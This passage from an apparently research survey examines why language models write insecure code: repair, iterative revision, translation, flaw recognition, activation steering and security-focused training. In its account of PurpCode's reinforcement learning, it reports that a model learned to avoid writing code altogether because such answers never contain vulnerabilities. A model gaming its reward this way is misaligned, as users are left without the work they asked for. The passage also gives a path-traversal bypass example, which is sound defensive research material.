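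The most informative comparisons change fewer things at once. Rawal and colleagues kept the instructions the same when they split one request into three, and the code changes the same when they asked for diffs. Wu and colleagues kept the flaw the same when they varied the amount of code to write. All of these variations affected the results, but each concerns only one aspect of task type. None of the experiments compares generation, completion, editing and refactoring directly.

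A direct comparison could use `save_upload` for all four tasks and test every finished program with the same attacks. Adding irrelevant text to the shorter requests would make all the requests the same length. Controlling for the supplied code is harder because a completion task always includes some. Completion would be almost the same as generation if the model received only the function's first line, while a model given everything except the last line would have little left to write.

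The tester would therefore also have to vary the supplied code within each task. Completion could start from lines that don't restrict the file type or from lines that do. Editing and refactoring could start from a safe version, to see whether the model preserves the check, and from an unsafe one, to see whether it adds the check or warns the programmer. The tester would also have to decide how to score a model that refactors the unsafe version faithfully without warning the programmer, who asked for the same behaviour but would probably have wanted to know about the flaw.

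## Task type: repairing and translating code

A request to repair code indicates that something is wrong, but the model may fix only the reported fault. As Xu and colleagues argued, the request directs the model's attention to the faulty lines. For example, if a programmer reports that visitors can upload scripts through `save_upload`, the model may restrict the file type but overlook that the function loads each whole file into memory, or that a new upload replaces any existing file with the same name.

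If this claim is right, we should expect repairs to fail in two ways. The model may leave other flaws in place, or its change may add a new one. Researchers have measured added flaws much more often than missed ones, since most tests of a repair cover only the reported flaw. The result also depends on what the programmer asks for. They may name the flaw, ask the model to find and fix whatever is wrong, or report an ordinary bug in code where a careless change would be dangerous.

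### Repairing a reported flaw

In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives, repaired a path traversal flaw. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the folder meant for the unpacked files. The repair checked whether the full path of each file started with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack but not the following one:

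```text
Permitted folder:       /tmp/x/target
Name in the archive:    ../target_EVIL/f
Where the file lands:   /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The last path passed because the check lacked a final slash, as in the earlier GitHub example. The plexus-utils developers fixed their check more than nine years later.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) uses this case to show that a repair can stop an attack without removing the flaw. In the paper's system, one agent attacks a program and another repairs it. Once the repair stops the attack, the first agent looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the repaired program. If a new attack works, the next repair must stop it.

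Tests of the system covered 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The agents received the type and location of each flaw, but not its CVE identifier, the official fix or any published attack. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another working attack after the repair had stopped the original one.

Iranmanesh and colleagues then scored the final repairs with attacks that the agents had never seen, and compared them with repairs that Claude Code made in a single attempt:

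| Attacks used for scoring | Stopped by a single attempt | Stopped after repeated attack and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

A single repair attempt failed to stop about a fifth of the attacks that the developers' own fix stopped. But it also stopped many attacks that the developers had missed, so the official fix isn't always a good standard for a complete repair. The researchers confirmed gaps in official fixes, and developers later closed 14 of them, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

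### Checking whether a repair is complete

The usual automatic checks on a repair repeat the known attack, run the developers' tests, and sometimes use a fuzzer to try variations of it. As *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out, a repair can pass all of these while the flaw remains reachable by another route. An expert who works out the cause of the flaw can usually tell whether a repair has removed it, but this takes too long to do for large numbers of repairs.

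An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the repair, for example because the program no longer builds. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore count such cases as inconclusive. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes another safeguard, undoing the repair to confirm that the attack works again. All 23 repairs in its small trial passed this check, and the median repair changed eight lines. However, the agent reported these outcomes itself, and the researchers didn't rerun the attacks. The check also doesn't cover attacks that the tester hasn't tried.

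The system in *CodeMechanic* (2026) produced 51 repairs that stopped the known attack, but when the researchers read them, they found that only 17 were equivalent to the developers' fix, in some cases with harmless extra checks. Another 17 broke something the program was supposed to do. The other 17 stopped the reported bug but left related problems that the developers' fix had addressed.

*ContraFix* (2026) reports similar failures on SEC-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. The benchmark accepted 77 wrong repairs, of which 44 were incomplete or too specific and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. In the multimedia software GPAC, one repair protected the function the attack had used but not other functions that update the same data. Another repair stopped an attack but also rejected legal headers that span several lines.

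A benchmark therefore needs new attacks to expose repairs that are too narrow, and unusual but legitimate inputs to expose repairs that are too strict. The narrow repairs partly support the claim by Xu and colleagues, since the models focused on the path the known attack had taken. But the models missed other routes to the same flaw, which is different from missing an unrelated flaw elsewhere in the program.

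### Asking a model to find and fix flaws

Sun and colleagues found that coding agents can often identify flaws in their own code when asked. The agents must still repair each flaw without adding another.

Surikov tested both steps with four Claude models and 26 requests for Python programs, covering nine types of flaw. One model reviewed each program. The model that had written the program then revised it, using the review, general security advice, and examples of real vulnerabilities of the same type. In a second version of the experiment, it also received the warnings from two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. The same analysers counted the warnings before and after the revision:

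| Model | Warnings per program at first | After the model's review | After the review and analyser warnings | Revisions that added a new type of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 18–22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 20–22% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 15–19% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 18–19% |

Across the four models, the review alone reduced warnings by 42%, and adding the analysers' warnings increased the reduction to 57%. The same analysers were used to test the repairs, so the models had effectively been told what they would be tested on. The larger reduction therefore may not mean that models repair a flaw more reliably when it is pointed out. The experiment checked that each revised program was valid Python but did not check whether it still worked as intended.

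Opus 4.8 gained least because its first drafts already had the fewest warnings. Almost one in five of its revisions added a type of warning that the first draft did not have. Automatically revising code that is already fairly secure can therefore introduce new security problems, although some of the new warnings may be false alarms.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of improving code. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, each completed ten partly written programs in each of four languages, ten times per program. Depending on the model and language, 40% to 90% of the completions contained a flaw.

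The models then wrote the code again, using one method at a time. Three of the methods changed the request by adding an insecure version to avoid, a list of security practices to follow, or security instructions that the model had written for itself. The fourth was fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, in this case secure programs. The table averages the results over the models, leaving GPT-5 out of the fine-tuning row because the researchers couldn't fine-tune it:

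| Method | Reduction in programs with a flaw | Tasks in which a new type of flaw appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure version to avoid | 12% | 20% |
| List of security practices | 36% | 23% |
| Instructions written by the model | 46% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 11% |

Fine-tuning did best on both measures, but its training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs used in the test. The result shows that a model can learn secure answers to particular tasks, but it is weak evidence that the model would write other programs more securely.

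Some new flaws came from the defences themselves. Models often added a regular expression, a pattern that text has to match, to check a visitor's input. Some of these were so inefficient that an attacker could send text that would keep the server busy for a very long time.

Other new flaws are less certain. A model's answers vary, so a second batch of ten programs would probably contain some new types of flaw even if the method stayed the same. Most of the models added improper input validation more often than any other type of flaw, but some CodeQL warnings of this type are doubtful. In one example from the study, CodeQL flagged a line in a standard safe database query. The scores also don't account for whether the revised programs worked.

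Revision should also be compared with generating the code again. Kadam gave several techniques the same number of model calls and compared them with generating several programs and keeping the best-ranked one, based mainly on analyser warnings. Choosing among several programs did at least as well as having the model criticise and revise its own code in most comparisons, including on the security benchmarks CWEval and BaxBench.

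Repeatedly giving the analyser's warnings back to the model did better only on the number of warnings. It also lowered the share of working programs by up to 10 percentage points on a test of short functions. Much of the apparent benefit of self-revision may therefore come from the extra attempts.

### Fixing ordinary bugs

Most bug reports don't mention security, but the fix can still introduce a vulnerability. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such cases in SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues and the changes that resolved them. They ran three static analysers on the files before and after each change. If at least two analysers reported something new in the same file, one of the researchers inspected it by hand.

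| Who made the changes | Issues | New vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

The last four rows are coding agents, at least three of which used Claude models that are now old. All the rates are below 1%, far lower than on benchmarks such as SusVibes, where every task carries a known security risk. Most issues in SWE-bench probably leave little room for a security mistake. Requiring two analysers to agree must also have excluded some real flaws.

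On the full set, Llama 3.3 introduced 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers, but this ratio depends heavily on the filtering. Before filtering, the analysers reported 1,440 new problems in Llama's changes and 1,398 in the developers'. For GPT-5.4 nano, the difference of three against two is too small to support a conclusion.

Llama's changes that introduced vulnerabilities affected 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its changes. The difference was much larger for OpenHands, but three issues accounted for 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities, and its change for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long.

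A bug in the web framework Django shows how a broad change can be dangerous. A faulty database query caused an error when Django checked a form. The developers removed the part of the expression that didn't belong in the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's usual way of building queries and assembled the SQL itself, inserting field names directly into the text, which could allow SQL injection. Focusing on the few faulty lines might have been safer, because the surrounding code already provided a defence.

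The study counts only vulnerabilities that a change added, so it doesn't measure how often models overlooked flaws already in the files. To measure that, a tester could put two unrelated flaws in the same program, ask the model to repair one, and record how often the other survives. The tester could then compare that rate with the rate when the model is asked to find and fix any flaws.

### Repeated rounds of improvement

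Programmers often ask for one improvement after another, and earlier results on editing and refactoring suggest that this can make code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested this over more rounds. They started with ten C and Java programs in which analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row, with no human changes between rounds. They repeated the process for each of four aims, producing 400 programs in total: more speed or less memory use, more features, better security, and unspecified improvement.

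Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. The abstract reports that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, but the paper doesn't explain that figure.

In one example, GPT-4o sped up a memory function in the first round by removing a bounds check, and by the tenth round it had added complex code that risked overflows. In another, after a vague request for improvement, it simplified a database query in the second round by removing the safeguard that kept text separate from commands.

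Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs, the same four aims and ten rounds. This gave 96 chains of revisions for each model. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of chains ended with more warnings from the static analyser Semgrep than they started with.

| Aim of the revisions | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains with more warnings in Chen and colleagues |
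|---|---|---|
| More features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 | 28.6% |

The percentages in the last column average 41%, which doesn't quite match the overall figure, so they may be approximate. Still, both studies found that security suffered most when the aim was to add features and least when the aim was to improve security. New features need more code, and Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities rose with the code's complexity. More than a quarter of the chains meant to improve security still ended with more warnings.

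Chen and colleagues found less alarming results when they repeated the experiment with three newer models, counting only critical and high-severity warnings. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average number of these warnings per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano but fell slightly for the other two.

These figures aren't comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, because that figure includes minor warnings. They suggest that a steep rise in serious vulnerabilities isn't inevitable, at least among flaws that Semgrep can detect. None of the three models is a current flagship.

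An analyser can also miss changes that weaken a program's defences. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a model, asked for an administrator shortcut, added a route around the permission checks and the analyser gave no warning. They therefore tested a rule that rejected any revision by GPT-5-Nano that added a Semgrep warning. With the rule, no chain of revisions ended with more serious warnings than it started with, but a language model reviewing the code found more security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of chains, compared with 12.5% without the rule.

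The researchers suggest the rule encouraged larger changes in places the analyser couldn't check. With 96 chains, though, the difference is only 20 against 12, which could be chance. Their system, which identifies security-critical parts of the code and rejects revisions that remove them, reduced the figure to 2.1%.

### Translating code into another language

A model that translates a program has to rewrite every line, so it may remove a flaw without being asked. *SoK*, the survey that also tested vulnerable examples in prompts, tested this on 199 working programs that people had written for five tasks, some with help from an AI assistant. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, translated each program into Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, except the one it was already in.

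Claude Sonnet 4 also judged whether the programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose it because it agreed with the existing security labels on the original programs better than the other models and the static analysers did, with an F1 score of 0.875. It judged 80.3% of the original programs vulnerable and 65.0% of the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations had the lowest rate, at 58.6%, and Qwen3's the highest, at 70.0%.

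The drop is more informative than the rates themselves. The paper gives a vulnerability rate of 76.2% under the original labels, but it also reports 143 secure programs and 56 insecure ones, which would make the rate 28%. If the researchers accidentally swapped the two counts, the rate would be 72%, and averaging over tasks instead of programs might explain the remaining difference.

The effect varied by task:

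| Task | Original language | Effect of translation |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | Little change |
| Sign messages | Python | Large reduction |
| Restrict access to files in one folder | Python | Little change |
| Add a record to an SQL database | JavaScript | Mixed |
| Write a number with thousands separators | C | Large reduction |

For message signing, the models consistently replaced predictable random-number generators with secure ones. Translating the number program from C into Python removed integer overflows, because Python's integers are limited only by available memory. Translating from C to other languages also removed memory errors, since those languages manage memory more safely.

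Translation into C tended to add flaws, mostly memory errors. For example, some C translations of the JavaScript database program had new pointer errors. Translation into Rust or Python usually reduced vulnerabilities, but several models made the database program less secure in Rust. SQL injection remained a problem in every target language because, although a language can prevent some flaws automatically, the model still has to write the query safely.

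The judge's accuracy on the translations is uncertain because the labels covered only the original Python, JavaScript and C programs. The researchers checked one integer overflow that the judge reported in Python and found it was a false alarm. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also assessed its own translations, though their vulnerability rate was close to the average, at 65.2%. The vulnerability rate doesn't show whether the translated programs still worked.

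A separate experiment in the same survey tested whether models could still translate code after changes such as rewriting a loop in another form. It measured the quality of the translations, not their security. Qwen3, for example, translated 88% of programs correctly from Java to Python but only 56% from Python to Java, mainly because its Java code didn't fit the tests' required format.

The effect of the language pair is also hard to separate from the effect of the task, because every C program wrote numbers with separators and every JavaScript program added a record to a database. The apparent benefit of translating out of C might therefore be smaller for a program whose main risk is a missing permission check, since translation would not add one. Measuring the effect of language alone would require the same tasks in several source languages, with exploit tests that work on every translation.

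## Why models write flaws they can recognise

Coding agents can often find a flaw in code they have just written, as they did about 70% of the time when Sun and colleagues asked them. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why they wrote those flaws. But reviewing code is easier than writing it in one respect, because being asked about a flaw gives the agent a reason to suspect that something may be wrong.

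### Choosing between secure and insecure code

Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, measured recognition separately from writing. They collected functions from real projects as they were before and after a security fix, showed a model both versions in random order, and asked it to pick one. In one example, the fix added a check that a pointer leads somewhere before the program copies data from it. Fourteen models each made 500 choices in C and C++ and 500 in Java, once without any mention of security and once with a request for the more secure version. The table gives the share of secure choices for some of them:

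| Model | C and C++ | C and C++, asked for security | Java | Java, asked for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Codestral 2508 | 68.0% | 60.8% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 64.4% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 48.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% | 58.8% |
| **Average of all 14** | **75.6%** | **77.7%** | **74.0%** | **77.0%** |

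Random guessing would score 50%, so these figures overstate how many flaws a model recognises. A model that recognises a share k of the flaws and guesses the rest would score k + (1 − k)/2. Under this assumption, GPT-5.4's score of 86.6% corresponds to recognising 73% of the flaws, and the average score of 75.6% to recognising about half.

The strongest models chose the secure version almost as often when nobody mentioned security. They therefore seem to favour secure code when shown both versions, but a model writing a function has to produce the secure version itself. Some of the preference could have other causes. A fix often adds a check, so a model that favoured longer code would also score well, and the repaired version may be more common in training data because the project kept it.

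Codestral and Qwen3 Coder Next, the two models specialised for coding, had two of the four lowest scores when the request didn't mention security. Damie and colleagues suggest that such models learn to prioritise working code. But Codestral scored much higher in that test than Mistral Large, a bigger general model from the same company, so specialisation can't be the only influence.

### Possible explanations

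A model learns to write code by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and code. If most public functions that open a file omit the path check, the most likely continuation omits it too. The collection also includes security advice and bug reports, from which the model can learn to recognise the omission. If insecure examples are the main cause, models should most often write the flaws most common in public code, and training on secure code should reduce them.

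Later training may also favour insecure code. Developers reward models for programs that pass tests, and functional tests rarely include an attack. This would teach a model to write whatever the tests require, without rewarding it for adding defences. Models could then get better at programming without writing more secure code, unless developers also rewarded security.

Models may also write flaws they can recognise because they prioritise matching the surrounding code. If so, flaws should appear or disappear depending on that code, as Sun and colleagues found. Such imitation can't explain flaws in a program that a model writes from a description alone.

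A model may instead process information about a flaw while writing it, but that information may have too little effect on which token comes next. If so, researchers should be able to detect the information in the model's activations, and strengthening it should improve the code without teaching the model anything new.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, security information might have so little influence because training rewards only working code.

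### Finding a direction for security

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for such traces in six models. For every token, a language model calculates a list of numbers, called activations, which its layers adjust in turn. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. These numbers define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where a property such as security may correspond to a direction.

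The researchers used pairs of short programs that differ mainly in whether they contain a vulnerability. They put both programs in one request, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would choose. Instead of waiting for an answer, they added each letter in turn and recorded the activations at that point. They then subtracted the activations for the insecure choice from those for the secure choice and averaged the differences:

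v = average of [a(secure choice) − a(insecure choice)]

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, and v is the direction for security. The secure program was labelled A in about half of the requests and B in the rest, so the effect of the letter largely cancels out. After about 50 pairs, adding more hardly changed the direction.

The researchers compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The Python and C++ directions had similarities of 0.85 to 0.95, so security seems to have much the same representation in both languages. The Java directions were somewhat less similar to the Python ones, at 0.58 to 0.88.

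They also built a direction for working code from programs with and without ordinary bugs. Its similarity to the security direction was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and highest in DeepSeek's coding model, at 0.44. If the models represent the two properties this separately, training that rewards working code could easily leave security unchanged.

The researchers then compared the activations for individual tokens with the security direction. In their example, two functions store passwords, one with a secure method and the other with MD5, which attackers can break. The three tokens that best matched the direction were all in the secure function, while tokens in the insecure function pointed strongly the other way. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw while they write it.

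One pair of functions can't show how often this happens. The name MD5 also appears in many warnings about weak security, so the activations may reflect that association more than an assessment of the program. No such token marks a missing path check, although activations on later tokens might still reflect the omission.

### Steering the model towards security

Activations can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Wendlinger and colleagues added the security direction to the activations while the model read the request and wrote the code:

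new activations = old activations + α × v

Setting α to 1 steers the model towards security, and setting it to −1 steers the model away. The method, called SCS-Code, steers at a single layer, chosen because steering there changed the model's choices between A and B the most.

They tested it on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 completion tasks in C, C++ and Python that cover 34 CWEs. They used unit tests to check whether the code worked, and two static analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, to look for flaws.

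| Model | Correct, no steering | Correct, towards security | Correct and secure, away from security | Correct and secure, no steering | Correct and secure, towards security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 80.3% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
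| Code Llama 7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Steering towards security raised the correct-and-secure rate of all six models, by an average of 4 points, though StarCoder2's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Steering away from security lowered the rate in four of them. Three models also wrote noticeably more working code when steered towards security, and only Code Llama wrote noticeably less.

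Stronger steering was less useful. Raising α as far as 3 for Llama 3.1 increased the share of code that passed the security checks, but fewer programs worked. A comment asking for secure code had a similar effect on StarCoder2. The model often responded by writing only more comments, and the share of working programs fell from 73% to 20%.

The gains were smaller on CWEval, which uses exploit tests. Steering added 1 to 3 points for the four models tested, and none scored much above 20%. With steering, about half of the DeepSeek model's working programs were still insecure, down from 60%.

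These results support the idea that models have some security information they don't fully use, since steering gave them no new information about the tasks. But most of the insecurity remained after steering. The models may lack the rest of the knowledge they need, or a single steering direction may capture only part of what they know. All six models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 16 billion parameters, so the balance between missing and unused knowledge could be different in current models.

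### Training the parts that judge security

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more lasting change. They asked six models to label programs as secure or insecure, then calculated which neurons most influenced the errors. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer calculates. The researchers selected 50 neurons per layer and trained only the parameters used to calculate them, using examples of secure code. Neurons with similar roles shared adjustments, so training changed an average of only 1.9 million values in models with billions of parameters.

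The models were versions of Code Llama, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On average across the models, the share of C++ programs judged secure rose from 33% to 88%, and the share of Java programs from 57% to 78%. These averages are calculated from the published results for each model and differ from the paper's own by up to about two percentage points.

This suggests that a model uses some of the same neurons to judge code and to write it. However, training the same number of randomly chosen neurons achieved more than half of the improvement in C++, though less than half in Java. Much of the gain therefore came from the secure examples rather than from the choice of neurons.

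The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The judge was a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained to label code as safe or unsafe. It mislabelled up to 16% of safe programs as unsafe, and it didn't check whether the code did what the user asked. One request specified a string long enough to cause a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated for the data. The original model followed the instruction, while the trained one added a size check. If other requests were like this, some of the low initial scores resulted more from following instructions than from careless coding.

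Thang and colleagues didn't evaluate flaws that require analysing several files or how the program will be deployed, so they left out code that is safe in one setting but vulnerable in another.

### Rewarding secure code

PurpCode, the system that won Liu and colleagues the defending track of Amazon's contest, trains a model to reason about security before it writes code. In the first stage, the researchers gave a model security rules relevant to each request and had it reason through them. For a program that loads a YAML file, for instance, the model should recognise that the standard `yaml.load` function is dangerous and recommend `yaml.safe_load`. The researchers kept answers that passed automatic checks and trained the model to produce the same reasoning without being given the specific rules.

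The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. At first, the model learned to answer without code, because such answers never contain a vulnerability. The researchers then gave the full reward only to answers that included secure code, and 0.8 to refusals. They also rewarded working programs on ordinary coding tasks.

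The table shows the results for a version based on Qwen2.5 14B:

| Test | Original model | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure according to CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec, secure according to CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Red-team conversations, secure according to CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CWEval in Python, working and secure | 48% | 52% | 52% |
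| HumanEval+, working solutions to short problems | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

The large gains in the first three rows show that a model's behaviour changes when training rewards code that an analyser accepts, as the explanation based on rewards predicts. But CodeGuru supplied part of the reward and also scored two of the tests. CodeLMSec used a different analyser but didn't check whether the programs worked.

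On CWEval, the only one of these tests that required each program to both work and be secure, the score rose by just four points. All the CWEval scores that Liu and colleagues report for models of this size are multiples of 4%, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that only one more program passed. Working code may therefore have become little more secure even though more programs passed the analyser, but a test this small could also miss a real gain.

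In an early trial, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was ineffective without the first stage, because the original model couldn't produce useful reasoning about security. This suggests that a model may need to learn how to apply a rule while writing code, even if it can already recognise code that breaks the rule. That would be consistent with Veracode's tests, in which reasoning models scored better.

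### Training on text that contains no code

Training on online comments can also affect the security of a model's code. In *SoK*, the survey that tested vulnerable examples in prompts, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 2,000 online comments. Some versions learned from harmless comments and others from toxic ones. The models then solved the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval. The paper reports that vulnerabilities rose by 16% after training on harmless comments and by 34% after toxic ones.

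Most of these "vulnerabilities" were warnings from Pylint, a general code-quality checker, even though the researchers had turned off several warnings unrelated to security. After eight passes through the comments, Llama's Pylint rate was 12.8% for the harmless version and 17.6% for the toxic one. But its rate on Bandit, which looks specifically for security problems, was 2.7% for both versions, up from 1.2% originally. This training may have made the code less secure, but the Bandit results show no sign that toxicity made a difference.

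The results for Qwen are weaker still. Three of the four comparisons between toxic and harmless training weren't statistically significant. Qwen also solved only 16% of the problems before any fine-tuning, compared with 49% for Llama, a general-purpose model a quarter of its size. This suggests that the test may have run or scored Qwen's answers incorrectly.

The experiment raises the possibility that parts of the training data other than insecure code also matter. The researchers didn't test whether the models could still recognise flaws, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning damaged the models' knowledge of security or only their use of it.

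### Whether the causes explain differences between requests

Most of this evidence concerns the average security of a model's code, and less of it explains why security varies with coding context, bug type and task type.

None of these studies compared requests for the same function in a private script and on a web server. SCS-Code adds the same direction to the model's activations for every request, whoever supplies the code's input, but the method could still help to study whether models distinguish between the two settings. A model would be doing so if its activations pointed more strongly away from security when it wrote an unsafe `read_picture` for a website than for a private script, even if the code was the same.

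When a model works in an existing project, imitation of the surrounding code remains the best-supported explanation for its flaws. Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to coherent text than to security, which fits the copying that Sun and colleagues observed. Nobody in these studies steered a model while it worked beside insecure code, so it is unclear whether stronger security information would overcome the imitation.

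Wendlinger and colleagues found some information about bug type in the activations of Llama 3.1. They used insecure programs with four types of flaw: unsafe use of `eval`, unsafe loading of stored objects, memory errors and poor input validation. A simple classifier could partly distinguish the four types using the activations, and its best F1 score was 0.72, at layer 14. But programs that manage memory look different from programs that call `eval`, whether or not they are secure. Since every example was insecure, the classifier may have recognised what the code was doing rather than what was wrong with it.

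Results after steering differed greatly between flaws. Out of ten attempts per task, the steered Llama 3.1 wrote an average of 9 secure programs when the risk was SQL injection, 7 when it was path traversal and none when it was log injection, although nearly all of its logging programs worked. Log injection was also one of the two weakest areas in Veracode's tests. The paper doesn't give the unsteered rates for each flaw, so it's unclear how much steering helped with each one.

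Training that rewards working code could explain this pattern, because a program can pass its functional tests without removing line breaks from its log entries. Insecure training data could explain it equally well if most public programs leave the line breaks in. Measuring how often a model writes each flaw before and after training on functional tests would help distinguish the two explanations.

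Poor recognition is less likely to explain why the security of generated code differs between programming languages. Damie and colleagues found that models recognised secure code almost as well in Java as in C and C++, while Veracode found that models wrote far less secure code in Java than in the other languages it tested. The comparison is rough because Veracode didn't test C or C++ and the two studies covered different flaws.

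Reviewing and writing code are different tasks, but none of these studies compares writing, completing, editing and refactoring. PurpCode's training covered several of these tasks, but the paper doesn't report results for each. A failure to use what they know about security might explain why models wrote less secure code as diffs than as whole programs. If this failure were the main problem, a separate review should help a great deal, but in Kabanov's study it helped only modestly.
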